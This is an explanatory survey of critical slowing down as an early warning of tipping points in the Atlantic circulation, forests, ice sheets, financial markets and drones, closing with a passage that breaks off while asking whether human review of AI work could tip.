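Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints*, tested whether problems with the data could explain what their co-author Boers had found. They made 20,000 versions of one temperature dataset, each consistent with its known errors, and used 200 published versions of another. The recovery rate fell significantly in 86 per cent of the first set and 65 per cent of the second. Over a century, the share of a disturbance left after a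 year grew by about 0.5.

They also replaced the 2021 significance test, which had overstated the significance of trends. The recovery rate still falls across the whole North Atlantic, but under the stricter test the decline is significant only in a smaller area, mainly along the North Atlantic Current. When they imitated the gap-filling in surrogate salinity records, it created false slowing, but much less than appears in the real data.

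The variance had no overall upward trend. It fell markedly from 1850 to the 1950s, which the researchers attribute to the growing number of readings. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the variance can't confirm the slowing.

### Putting a date on the collapse

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) predicted when the circulation would collapse. They fitted the fold equation to a temperature fingerprint, assumed that the safety margin shrinks at a constant rate, and calculated when it would reach zero. Their estimate was around the middle of the century, with a range that ScienceBlog gives as 2025 to 2095.

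*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to 1,000 simulated records from each of several simple models. On a standard model of the circulation that does have a fold, the estimated dates were considerably too early. On a model with a trend and increasingly persistent shocks but no tipping point, the method still gave collapse dates, with 19 per cent before 2023 and almost none after 2200.

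The Ditlevsens had shown that their equation fitted the observed record well. But it fitted the records from the wrong models about as well, so a good fit can't show that the equation is the right one.

The fitted equation also implies that the circulation originally recovered from a disturbance in about 0.32 years, with less than 5 per cent of the disturbance remaining after one year. But in full climate models, the strongest swings in the circulation last between 5 and 100 years, and the method can mistake one of these natural swings for a trend towards collapse.

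The assumption that the forcing increases in a straight line is also doubtful. Pollution particles in the air probably slowed the weakening of the Atlantic circulation in recent decades, and Greenland's meltwater does not increase in a straight line. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tied the forcing to the logarithm of carbon dioxide emissions, which would keep rising in a straight line only in an extreme scenario with rapid growth in fossil fuel use and no climate policy.

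The choice of data changed the date most. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the Ditlevsens' own code to other temperature datasets and other accepted fingerprints:

| Data | Estimated date of collapse |
|---|---|
| The Ditlevsens' dataset and fingerprint | around mid-century |
| Same fingerprint, another dataset (ERSSTv5) | after the year 3000 |
| ERSSTv5 with other fingerprints | up to beyond 4700 |
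| 200 versions of a third dataset (HadCRUT5), with a north–south temperature difference as fingerprint | never, in 47 of the 200 |

The Ditlevsens' dataset is the only one in which the variance rises over the whole period, and at least part of that rise comes from how its compilers filled the early gaps. In the version of this study that *Science Advances* published in 2024, the dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

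Even with these uncertainties, a record can show that recovery is slowing, but it can't date the collapse. In one dataset, the trend in the recovery rate had a spread of 40 per cent. Suppose a quantity that reaches zero at the collapse has lost a quarter of its value in a century. At that pace, it will reach zero in another 300 years. If the true trend is 40 per cent steeper, the time left is about 210 years, and if it is 40 per cent shallower, 500 years. With twice that error, the range is about 170 to 1,500 years. The direction of the trend is fairly safe, because only an error of at least two and a half times the spread would bring it to zero.

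In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) reaffirmed that past records cannot reliably date a collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). Predicting that the circulation will weaken is different from predicting when it will collapse. A study in spring 2026 projected a 51 per cent weakening by 2100, and climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) criticised some journalists for reporting this as a more than 50 per cent chance of tipping this century.

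### Twenty-seven simulated oceans

Researchers can measure the current itself in a climate model and check whether the fingerprint follows it. Boers and colleagues (2026, *PLOS Climate*) examined simulations of 1850 to 2014 from 27 models. They looked for changes in the recovery rate, autocorrelation and variance of the sea-surface index and of the current's strength at two latitudes. No model showed slowing recovery in the index, which disagrees markedly with the observations.

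*No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, a preprint the group released two years earlier (Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues, 2024), covers 133 runs of the 27 models. The recovery rate of the index fell significantly in only 4 runs, when about 7 would be expected by chance. All three indicators of the index changed significantly in the observations, but no run had significant changes in all three.

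The lack of slowing in the simulations can support the observed signal. Winds, air pollution and much else also affect temperatures in the subpolar Atlantic, and the simulations include them. If one of these could make the index recover more slowly, it should have done so in at least some of the simulations. Since it did not, a change in the circulation becomes the most likely explanation of the slowing in the real ocean. This reasoning assumes that at least some of the models represent any such process well, as Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2026) state on a conference poster.

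A sceptic would answer that the models then have to simulate winds and pollution well enough to rule them out, yet be wrong about the stability of the circulation. This is possible, because the circulation is hard to simulate and the models may make it too stable. But they also simulate the same patch of sea poorly in other ways. In many runs the circulation strengthened over the historical period, partly because the models exaggerate the effect of pollution, while the observed index fell by about 0.5 degrees per century. The simulated oceans also have a temperature for every place and month, so they can't show what effect gaps in the real data might have.

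Nobody has measured how often the index would detect a real loss of stability, because the circulation does not collapse before 2100 in any of these models. In the runs, the recovery rate gave a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time. If the signal appeared in 30 per cent of oceans that were losing stability, seeing it would multiply the odds of such a loss by ten, but if it appeared in only 3 per cent, seeing it would not change the odds.

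The little evidence on this point is discouraging. In the preprint, the recovery rate of the current itself fell significantly in 32 of 266 series, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and four models stood out. If the circulation in those models was losing stability, the index did not detect it. The researchers also know of two models whose circulation collapses if the simulation runs far enough into the future. One, CESM2, shows strong signs of slowing in its historical runs, but the other, GISS-E2-1-G, does not.

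The preprint therefore concluded that the results could neither confirm nor deny that the method can detect an approaching collapse. In the 2026 paper, Boers and colleagues conclude more firmly that the simulated circulation is not losing stability and that the observed slowing is probably a sign of a change in the real one.

*Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, a September 2026 preprint, raises another objection. In the fold equation, the level of the system and its recovery rate fall together, so a circulation that has lost much of its stability should also have weakened. If it hasn't, an approaching fold is less plausible, although natural variation could hide a small decline.

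The models make it less likely that chance or ordinary weather produced the observed slowing, but it is still unclear whether the circulation did. The case would be much stronger if someone showed the index slowing in a model whose circulation later collapsed.

### Forest and ice

Boulton, Lenton and Boers reported a similar signal on land in *Pronounced loss of Amazon rainforest resilience since the early 2000s* (2022). They measured autocorrelation in satellite records of vegetation and concluded that more than three quarters of the forest had lost resilience.

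Long satellite records usually combine several instruments because no single satellite lasts long enough. Ben-Yami and colleagues warn that combining them can bias the signals of slow recovery. A newer satellite with smaller errors would raise the measured autocorrelation of an unchanged forest, as slower recovery would, but it would also lower the measured variance, which slower recovery raises.

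The Amazon, unlike the Atlantic, offers thousands of separate patches to compare. The patches are not independent, since they share the same droughts and are measured by the same satellites, but an instrument fault should affect wet and dry districts, or remote and settled ones, in much the same way. *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space* also describes warning signs in the Amazon that appear as local vegetation patterns and develop within years.

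Boers and Rypdal (2021) found slowing recovery in the height of the central-western Greenland ice sheet, which they reconstructed from melt rates in three ice cores. The simple model they fitted placed the tipping point at temperatures that the region may already have reached. In the 2023 paper on tipping dates, Boers and his co-authors warn against treating this as the real threshold, let alone using it to predict a date, since nobody knows how well three cores represent the whole ice sheet.

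### A signal with no repeat

Climate models can show how much a single history might mislead. The modellers ran CanESM5, one of the 27 models, ten times with the same physics and outside conditions, including greenhouse gases. In those ten runs, 8 of the 30 series for the index and the current showed a significant fall in recovery rate, so observers with data from only one run might or might not have seen a warning. Ten runs of another model, IPSL-CM6A-LR, showed no such signal in any of the 30 series. Boers and colleagues therefore recommend using many runs to study the circulation's stability, but the real ocean has only one history.

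Natural transitions rarely repeat, but North Africa has had more than one humid period. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* compares two that ended about 379,000 and 5,900 years ago. Starting more than a thousand years before each ending, the climate flickered, with regularly recurring extreme events that lasted 20 to 80 years. Seeing the same pattern twice makes coincidence less likely. However, flickering is a different signal from slow recovery, and these two cases don't show how often flickering occurs without a collapse following.

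The fingerprint of the Atlantic circulation recovers more slowly than it did a century ago, so the circulation may be less stable now. Turning that into a probability of collapse would require a base rate and a sensitivity, and nobody has either. Researchers can still check the idea, because if the circulation is losing stability, recovery should keep slowing, and the slowing should eventually appear in direct measurements of the current. Studies of the fingerprint use 60-year windows, so the direct record, which began in 2004, won't fill one until 2064.

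## Financial crises

Financial markets have crashed many times, and exchanges record prices by the day, the minute and the individual trade, so researchers have far more data to test than in climate science. Markets have a strong reinforcing feedback. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money must sell when the price falls too far, which pushes the price down further and forces others to sell. A market in which debts have slowly built up could therefore be near a tipping point, in which case it should recover more slowly from small disturbances before it crashes. The rival view is that large pieces of bad news cause crashes, which would leave no warning to detect beforehand.

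### Four crashes in five stock indices

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, looked for slowing before crashes in the Dow Jones (1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008), the S&P 500 and NASDAQ (1987, 2000 and 2008), and Germany's DAX and Britain's FTSE (2000 and 2008). Each record covered about 1,000 trading days and ended at the index's peak in the crash year. For the Dow, that peak came at least a month before each crash. They removed the trend, used a 500-day sliding window and measured Kendall's τ over the final 250 days.

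Autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all before every crash. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes in the Dow. The other indices gave broadly similar results, though the statistical support was weaker in the S&P 500 and NASDAQ. Before 2000, variance rose much more strongly in NASDAQ, which includes many technology companies, than in the other American indices.

Fast fluctuations in the indices grew about as much as slow ones, as they would if the shocks had grown and the recovery rate had not changed. In a system with recovery rate k and shocks of strength σ, the strength of the fluctuations at frequency ω is proportional to σ²/(k² + ω²). If k falls from 1 to 0.5, the slowest fluctuations become four times as strong, but those at ω = 2 become only 18 per cent stronger. If σ² doubles instead, fluctuations of every frequency double in strength and the autocorrelation stays the same.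 Guttal and his co-authors concluded that crashes are probably jumps out of an equilibrium that is still stable. In their simulations, gradually strengthening the noise caused such a jump far from any tipping point, with rising variance and no trend in autocorrelation.

They then searched 115 years of Dow prices for very strong upward trends in variability (τ above 0.9) and found 16. Nine came before a crisis and seven were false alarms. The paper gives the shortest lead time as three months, but by its own dates one signal began only 57 days before the 1973 oil shock. The longest lead time was more than four years.

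Seven of the 16 signals were followed by a crisis within a year. Signals at random dates would be followed by one about 7 per cent of the time, because there were eight crises in 115 years. The signals did much better than that, but the comparison overstates their accuracy because the researchers matched each signal to the nearest recorded crisis, including lesser ones such as an Israeli oil crisis in 1983. If only the four great crashes count, 3 of the 16 signals succeeded.

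In data up to September 2015, variability was rising strongly in NASDAQ and the DAX, and Guttal's group suggested that a continued rise over the next few months could mean a crisis was coming. *Indicator from the graph Laplacian of stock market time series cross-sections* (Kang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) lists a selloff that began in August 2015. The next general stock market crash on its list came in February 2020.

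### The same question, crisis by crisis

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, used shorter records because they expected any trend to develop over months rather than years. They analysed the last 200 and the last 500 trading days before each market's peak, with a window half as long as the record. For 2008 they analysed two measures of fear alongside the S&P 500. The TED spread is the gap between the interest rate that banks charge each other and the rate on US government bills, and the VIX measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing. The table gives the trend in autocorrelation, with P-values from 1,000 surrogates made from randomly drawn daily price changes.

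| Crisis and series | τ, 200 days | P-value | τ, 500 days | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.045 | −0.57 | 0.84 |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.90 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008 crisis, S&P 500 | −0.64 | 0.87 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008 crisis, TED spread | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.38 | 0.70 |
| 2008 crisis, VIX | −0.60 | 0.87 | −0.51 | 0.83 |

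Black Monday was the only crisis preceded by significant slowing, and the trend reverses in the longer of the two records. Before the dot-com crash, autocorrelation fell in both records. Before the 2008 crisis, only the TED spread showed any slowing, and only in the shorter record.

Including those for standard deviation and a third indicator, the study ran 36 tests. Two gave P-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. The second was for the TED spread, and Diks and colleagues traced it to a short stretch of unusually large swings. If the researchers had treated overlapping windows as independent instead of using surrogates, 34 of the 36 trends would have counted as significant, 22 of them downward.

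Their results do not support rising variability as a dependable warning either. Before the 2008 crisis, the standard deviation of the S&P 500 fell over the last 200 days (τ = −0.76) but rose over the last 500 (τ = 0.76, P = 0.052). Guttal's group used a 500-day window, which Diks and colleagues consider too long to follow trends that develop within months. Neither study can settle which length is right, because each covers only a handful of crashes. Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti (2016), in *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, also got mixed results for ten European exchanges and the United States around 2008, depending on the series they used.

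### Trades every fifteen seconds

Daily prices may be too sparse to show warning signals. Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018) tested this in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, using the exchange rates of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the yen. Currencies trade so often that the researchers could start with a price every 15 or 30 seconds, then discard more and more of the data. They counted a warning only if autocorrelation, variance and the share of slow fluctuations all rose significantly at the same time and ended unusually high.

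For the Australian dollar between 2005 and 2010, most of the warnings in the 15-second data still appeared at sampling intervals of up to 2 minutes, but most disappeared at intervals longer than 10 minutes. The largest crash, on 6 October 2008, was over within 10 to 15 minutes, but warnings had appeared for up to three days beforehand. Someone with one price a day would have had only three measurements from those three days. The test was rough because Wen and colleagues needed 600-hour windows to fit the longest intervals.

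They also found that a large movement (one in the top 5 per cent) was between 1.7 and 12 times as likely after a recent warning as without one. The chance of a large movement after a warning was above 10 per cent in most cases, but many of the warnings were still false.

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose their settings to perform well on the same data. Variance gave the best result, but a tipping point may not be needed to explain this. Markets have calm and volatile periods, so a market that is already volatile is likely to make another large movement, up or down. Sparse data does not explain every negative result. Guttal's group report that one-minute prices for the American indices gave similar results to daily prices, although they do not show the one-minute results.

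### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests have given broadly similar results. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) examined seven Bitcoin crashes between 2022 and 2025 in the market for perpetual futures, contracts that let people bet on a price with borrowed money. In the largest, on 10 October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of these bets within a few hours.

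Garcia Seuma ran each analysis with 39 combinations of settings. The autocorrelation of the price rose significantly in 67 to 85 per cent of the combinations before five of the crashes, but in only 3 and 10 per cent before the other two. Those two crashes followed sudden news about tariffs, and when a market changes its prices within minutes of an announcement, there is no slow approach to measure. The April 2025 crash also concerned tariffs, but traders knew the date of that announcement in advance, and autocorrelation did rise before the crash.

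This would explain much of the disagreement, but it is a hypothesis drawn from seven events. The trends were also weak. Before the August 2024 crash the typical τ was 0.05, meaning the later value was higher in 52.5 per cent of pairs. Garcia Seuma did not compare the price signal with ordinary periods, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Rising variance was too common to be useful as a warning.

Before the October 2025 crash, slowing appeared in measures of borrowing and order flow instead of price, but in August 2024 the pattern was reversed, so evidence from a single crash can be misleading. Only one change preceded all six crashes with the necessary data. The balance between aggressive buying and selling became less variable, the opposite of what theory predicts. A comparison with 300 ordinary moments suggests this was unlikely to be chance, but two of the six crashes looked no different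 from ordinary periods, so the change can't serve as an alarm for any particular crash.

*The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) reports a clearer failure. It used autocorrelation and variance in small investors' orders to predict when the effect of large investors' trades on prices would reverse direction. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.504 and 0.560, barely better than guessing. The paper attributes this to herding starting too suddenly for a warning to build up.

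### Why prices may not show the slowing

Traders can make money from slow recovery. If a share that fell 10 per cent below its equilibrium reliably climbed back over ten days, people would buy it on the first day and it would recover at once. This competition leaves prices close to a random walk, in which each price is the last one plus an unpredictable change. A random walk has no equilibrium to return to, so its recovery rate is zero in good times and bad.

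The usual analysis produces a recovery time even for a random walk, which has none. Subtracting the average of the last 20 days from a random walk leaves fluctuations with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.92, which converts to a recovery time of 12.5 days. With a 50-day average, the figures are 0.97 and 32 days. These figures depend on the length of the average and would be the same however fragile the market was. The absence of slowing before crashes is therefore weaker evidence that they happen without a tipping point. Growing noise is still a good explanation of the indices' behaviour, but prices might look the same if a tipping point were approaching in something they do not measure.

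That something could be the amount of debt, or banks' willingness to lend to each other. The American housing market is suggestive because houses change hands slowly and few people can trade on a pattern within days. Diks and colleagues cite work by Tan and Cheong that found critical slowing down there around the subprime crisis. But Guttal's group doubts whether such findings hold up when the settings of the analysis change.

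A crash can also spread through debts, because a bank's failure costs its lenders money and may make them fail too, even if they had shown no weakness of their own. Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, studied what Dutch banks owed each other from 1998 to 2008. After allowing for the number of debts, they found that many features of the network changed abruptly in 2008, and that nobody could have predicted the change from those features. They did find earlier signs with a different analysis, but these disappeared when they reconstructed the network from partial data about each bank, as regulators routinely do. The data were also quarterly, and a panic can begin and end between two such measurements.

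### A signal from the links

Rick Quax, Drona Kandhai and Peter Sloot looked for warning signs in interest rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. They calculated how far a change in one rate could still be traced in the others. This distance grew before Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008. According to the University of Amsterdam's *information transmission a good predictor of credit crisis*, this measure could have given an automatic warning three to six months ahead. Instability that had built up for years in the dollar market spilled over into the euro market about three months before the crisis.

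This is a single collapse, and the researchers knew about it when they tested the measure, so the result is open to the prosecutor's fallacy. Guttal's group also suspects that the measure is related to variance, in which case it may reflect the same growing swings. But the idea has spread. Kang's team, which includes one of the researchers behind the currency study, now detects crashes from correlations between hundreds of stocks, because warnings based on a single series ignore those links. *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability* (2026) applies a related method to trading activity on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and reports signs of large price movements within days, though the method needs refinement before anyone can use it.

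### When people know the signal

If a signal did work, people would act on it. The University of Amsterdam expects this to help, because banks and pension funds could change their behaviour when the indicator rises. Diks and colleagues warn that traders, as "atoms that can think", may sell at once if they learn that a crash is likely, and so cause it. A signal that everyone trusted could therefore give no advance warning.

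Both reactions also distort the signal's record, although the signal itself is as good as before. Suppose that 30 of every 100 warnings would be followed by a crash if nobody knew about them. If banks reduce their risks in time to prevent half of these crashes, only 15 warnings in 100 will seem correct. If panic also turns 10 of the false alarms into crashes, the figure rises to 25.

Unlike lakes, people react to forecasts about themselves. They also react to each other, so an investor who has seen no warning may sell because others are selling. Other groups react in the same ways when they learn that someone is watching for signs of collapse, including reviewers who know that someone is timing their corrections. How well a signal worked before people knew about it may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works afterwards.

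## Drones and other machines held stable by feedback

Machines give an unusually clean test of whether slow recovery is a warning of collapse, because engineers can damage a machine a little at a time, run it until it fails, repair it and start again. Nobody can do that with a market or an ocean. Like human oversight, and unlike lakes, these machines also have feedback that people designed to catch and correct deviations.

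A controller is the part of a machine that measures what the machine is doing, compares this with what it should be doing, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this by switching a heater on and off, and a drone's flight controller does it by adjusting the rotor speeds, often a thousand or more times a second. Engineers call this a closed loop because the results of each action return to the controller as new measurements.

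For engineers, loss of control means that this loop has become unstable. Damage or some other fault makes the feedback fragile, and then a small disturbance sets off an instability that the machine can't recover from in time. Sriwijaya Air flight SJ-182 crashed in this way shortly after take-off on 9 January 2021. Investigators blamed faults that had built up in the aircraft, together with control systems that overcompensated and reacted late. (People who write about AI use the phrase more loosely. A former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute describes it as slippery in *Engineering a Safer World*.)

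The usual ways of keeping a machine within safe limits rely on a mathematical model of it, and the model becomes inaccurate when the machine wears or breaks. Good controllers make this worse because they compensate for damage, which hides it until they can no longer compensate.

### Cutting the propellers

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, looked for slowing in quadrotors, small drones with four propellers. They cut the blade tips of one propeller at a time. Their main drone, which flew itself, consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage. The damaged propeller shook the drone's motion sensors, the controller overcorrected, the rotor speeds swung violently and the drone shot upwards, which is known as a flyaway. It occasionally lost control at 15 per cent damage in demanding flight. At 10 per cent it followed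 its course almost as well as an undamaged drone.

The team completed 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 with no damage, 105 at 10 per cent and 92 at 15 per cent. Short flights at fixed levels of damage are much like the bursts of measurement that Delecroix and colleagues proposed. The drone hovered, circled or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. The researchers recorded each rotor's speed 500 times a second, subtracted a moving average of three measurements, and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window of 0.6 seconds. Each rotor's score was its median autocorrelation over the flight, so each flight had four scores.

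The scores rose with damage. The probability that a random score from the flights at 10 per cent damage was higher than one from the undamaged flights (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.59 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.63). At 15 per cent damage it was 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80).

A figure of 0.76 is good compared with the results for beehives and stock markets, but the signal would still make a weak alarm on its own. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that only 5 per cent of undamaged scores exceed would catch about a quarter of the scores at 15 per cent damage and about a tenth of those at 10 per cent. The damaged scores varied more, so the true shares are probably higher. Pooling the rotors also weakened the signal, because most of the rise came from the damaged one. The researchers treated the four scores from a flight as independent, although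 they share the same wind and controller, so the confidence intervals are too narrow.

The comparison shows that the score can detect damage. Because all 247 flights ended without a crash, it does not show whether a flight about to fail scores higher than an equally damaged flight that continues safely, which is what a pilot would want to know.

The team then repeated the test on a similar drone with different control software, flown by a human pilot. This software depends less on the sensors that vibration disturbs, and the drone could still hover at 55 per cent damage. Its autocorrelation also rose as the damage grew. Because a propeller cut that is dangerous under one controller can be harmless under another, it makes sense to monitor the whole feedback loop instead of inspecting the blades.

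The scores also revealed weaknesses that nobody had built in. Damage to a rear rotor raised the autocorrelation more than damage to a front one, probably because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. Damage on the left had a slightly larger effect than damage on the right, and the rear left motor ran 5 degrees warmer than the others.

### What the score can't tell an operator

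Van Beers and colleagues did not try to predict the moment of failure. In their preprint, *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025), they acknowledge that the score does not show how close the machine is to the threshold or what is causing the problem, so it is hard to know from the score alone how to restore stability. The score is also relative to an earlier recording of the machine in good health. If the machine was already close to instability when it was recorded, it may fail before the score changes noticeably. The method also needs a variable that reflects the loss of stability and can be measured accurately and often enough. For a drone, rotor speed is a natural choice because it reflects the controller's commands and also drives the flight. For many other systems, finding such a variable is an open problem.

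The score is an index of how the loop handles the quickest fluctuations, not a recovery time. The researchers subtract such a short moving average that only those fluctuations remain. They also chose their settings so that a healthy drone would score about 0.5. With 500 measurements a second, the formula k = −ln(φ)/Δt would turn that score into a recovery time (1/k) of about 3 milliseconds, which is faster than the motors can change speed.

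Researchers can use simulations to test how well this index tracks approaching failure, because they know exactly how close a simulated system is to failing. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, simulated a cart that balances an upright pole by moving back and forth. They multiplied the force that tips the pole by increasingly large factors and ran the simulation 100 times for each factor.

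| Tipping force (normal = 1) | Average tilt of the pole (radians) | Median lag-1 autocorrelation | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.544 | not computed | 98% |

Between a force of 1 and a force of 2, the autocorrelation rose while the pole stood almost as straight as before, so in this case the signal came before any visible change in the machine's performance. But the autocorrelation was only 0.83 at the last stable setting, although in theory it should approach 1 at the threshold, so it could not have shown how much margin remained. In a second experiment, the researchers made the cart lighter, which forces the controller to react faster. At 0.2 kilograms, the median autocorrelation was 0.79 and 1 pole in 100 fell. At 0.1 kilograms, they all fell. The first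 experiment had also produced a value of 0.79, but with no falls and a quarter of the way still to go before the last stable setting.

Van Beers and colleagues also simulated a quadrotor that loses thrust in one rotor. It could hover even with 90 per cent of that rotor's thrust gone, but with 80 per cent gone it lost control every time it tried to fly a figure of eight. The autocorrelation while hovering rose with the loss of thrust. The simulation had no vibration, which helps answer the objection that vibration from damaged blades might alone have raised the autocorrelation in the propeller study.

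Real flights only partly supported the idea that an operator could detect a damaged rotor safely by hovering the drone before attempting anything difficult. With about 14.5 per cent of one rotor's thrust gone, five hovering flights looked no different from those of a healthy drone. The loss showed up in the autocorrelation only when the drone flew figures of eight, which it still did well. At 21.5 per cent, autocorrelation during hovering was clearly higher, but of the five figure-of-eight flights, three ended in crashes and two in flyaways. Hovering therefore revealed the damage at the level where the drone was already failing in harder flight, but not at the level before it.

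### Forecasting the last second

Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, did try to predict when control would fail. They used recordings of drones commanded to spin at up to 2,000 degrees a second. The motors respond to each command with a short delay, which during such a fast spin makes the drone rock more and more until it crashes. They counted control as lost when the drone had tilted past 90 degrees.

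Autocorrelation alone produced too many false alarms. Their forecaster therefore checks whether the latest values are closer to a reference from normal flight or to one from near the tipping point. It does this over three periods at once, ranging from a fraction of a second to a second and a half. The shortest period triggers an alarm first, and the forecaster uses the gaps between successive alarms to estimate when the longest will follow. The tipping-point reference can also be set without data from a real crash. When the researchers assumed autocorrelations between 0.9 and 1, as theory suggests, the forecaster detected the same number of crashes in one of the drones, but slightly later.

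| Drone | Losses of control detected | Normal flights with a false alarm | Average error of the forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 (spin) | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 | 0.03 s |
| CineGo (spin) | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 | 0.2 s |
| SuperKnight5 (flyaway) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 3.1 s |
| DamselFly (flyaway) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 | 0.7 s |

The longest forecasts came 0.9 seconds ahead. On the DataCan75 the average was 0.44 seconds, enough time for well over a thousand corrections because its controller updates 4,000 times a second. Neural networks trained on the same drone's crashes triggered alarms before the spin had even begun in 6 to 32 of the 49 flights, compared with 1 for the new method.

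The researchers tuned the forecaster on the first two drones, so the last two rows are the fairer test. It detected all eight flyaways without having been given an example of one, though it did need a record of each new drone's normal flight, and the DamselFly also needed different window lengths. Its timing was less accurate on the new drones, with errors of 0.7 and 3.1 seconds. Even on the DataCan75, individual forecasts were typically about half a second early or late, which is more than the average warning time. The method is therefore much better at detecting that control is about to fail than at predicting when. It cannot forecast sudden failures, such as a collision or a broken rotor.

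### When delay itself causes the failure

Delay played a part in the spinning drones and in the crash of SJ-182, and it can make a stable loop unstable without any other fault. Consider a warehouse manager who wants to get rid of surplus stock. Each week she cuts deliveries by half of the surplus, but her stock report is τ weeks old. If x is the surplus (negative for a shortage), then

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ), with k = 0.5 per week.

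If her report were up to date, the surplus would shrink smoothly with a recovery time of 2 weeks. Because the report is old, she keeps cutting deliveries after the surplus is gone and creates a shortage.

To find out when this happens, we can substitute x = exp(λt), which gives λ = −k·exp(−λτ). With z = λτ, this becomes z·exp(z) = −kτ. For real z, the lowest value of z·exp(z) is −1/e, reached at z = −1. So if kτ is greater than 1/e, or about 0.37, no solution decays without oscillating, and the stock overshoots. The loop fails when the swings stop dying out. At that point λ = iω, where ω is the angular frequency of the swings, and the equation requires ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so the limit is kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. With k = 0.5 per week, overshoot begins at a delay of about 0.7 weeks and control fails at about 3.1 weeks.

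| Delay τ (weeks) | Recovery time once correction is under way (weeks) | What happens to a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | shrinks smoothly |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | shrinks smoothly |
| 1 | 1.3 | overshoots slightly |
| 2 | 6.3 | each swing is about half the size of the last |
| 3 | about 90 | each swing is 94% of the size of the last |
| 3.5 | none | swings grow |

As the delay grows, the recovery time at first gets shorter, because the manager is reacting to an older and larger surplus and so corrects harder. It then becomes 70 times longer as the delay goes from one week to three. Someone who watched only the recovery time would be reassured at first and have little time to react later, so watching the delay itself would be more useful here. Late detection can cause control to fail as well as result from failing control, which matters wherever a growing review backlog delays detection.

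Whether autocorrelation shows the problem depends on the sampling interval, as it does near a Hopf bifurcation. At the stability limit, the stock swings with a period of four times the delay, or 12.6 weeks, so the lag-1 autocorrelation would be about 0.88 in a weekly record and about −0.42 in a record taken every four weeks.

The manager could tolerate a longer delay by correcting more gently. If she cut deliveries by a quarter of the surplus instead of half, control would not fail until the report was 6.3 weeks old, but with a fresh report she would need twice as long to clear a surplus. Van Beers and colleagues demonstrate the same trade-off in a simulated weight on a spring, held in place by a slow motor. The loop becomes unstable when the strength of the controller's response exceeds a limit, and the autocorrelation rises as the response approaches that limit.

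Overshoot happens only when someone keeps acting on an outdated total. A mechanic who finds a loose bolt three weeks late and tightens it once has not overshot. Delay can therefore destabilise a process in which people adjust a running total, as the manager does, but not one in which they fix faults one at a time.

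## Whether human review of AI work can have a tipping point

People who review AI work usually fix faults one at a time, so late correction alone should not make their work unstable. Review could have a tipping point only if a reinforcing feedback made errors harder to clear as they piled up. Whether that happens depends on what reviewers do when they have more to check.

The comparison with a lake works like this:

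| In a lake | In human review of AI work |
|---|---|
| Algae in the water | The stock of unresolved AI errors, or of unreviewed work |
| A storm that clouds the water | A burst of errors |
| The water clearing again | Reviewers working the stock down |
| Phosphorus flowing in | The volume of work that people delegate to AI |
| The lake turning murky for good | A stock that keeps growing whatever the reviewers do |

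The first row covers both the backlog of unreviewed work, which a manager can count, and undetected errors, which a manager can't. A team that approves work without reading it reduces that backlog but adds to the undetected errors.

Bursts are a realistic disturbance because AI errors seem to cluster. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analyzes recorded sessions of AI coding agents. A statistical model that used the timing of earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model without that history. The test covered only 78 sessions with 52 errors, and the researchers call it exploratory. Clustered errors would also make recovery speed harder to measure, because shocks that resemble one another can look like slow recovery.

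### Reviewers with a fixed capacity

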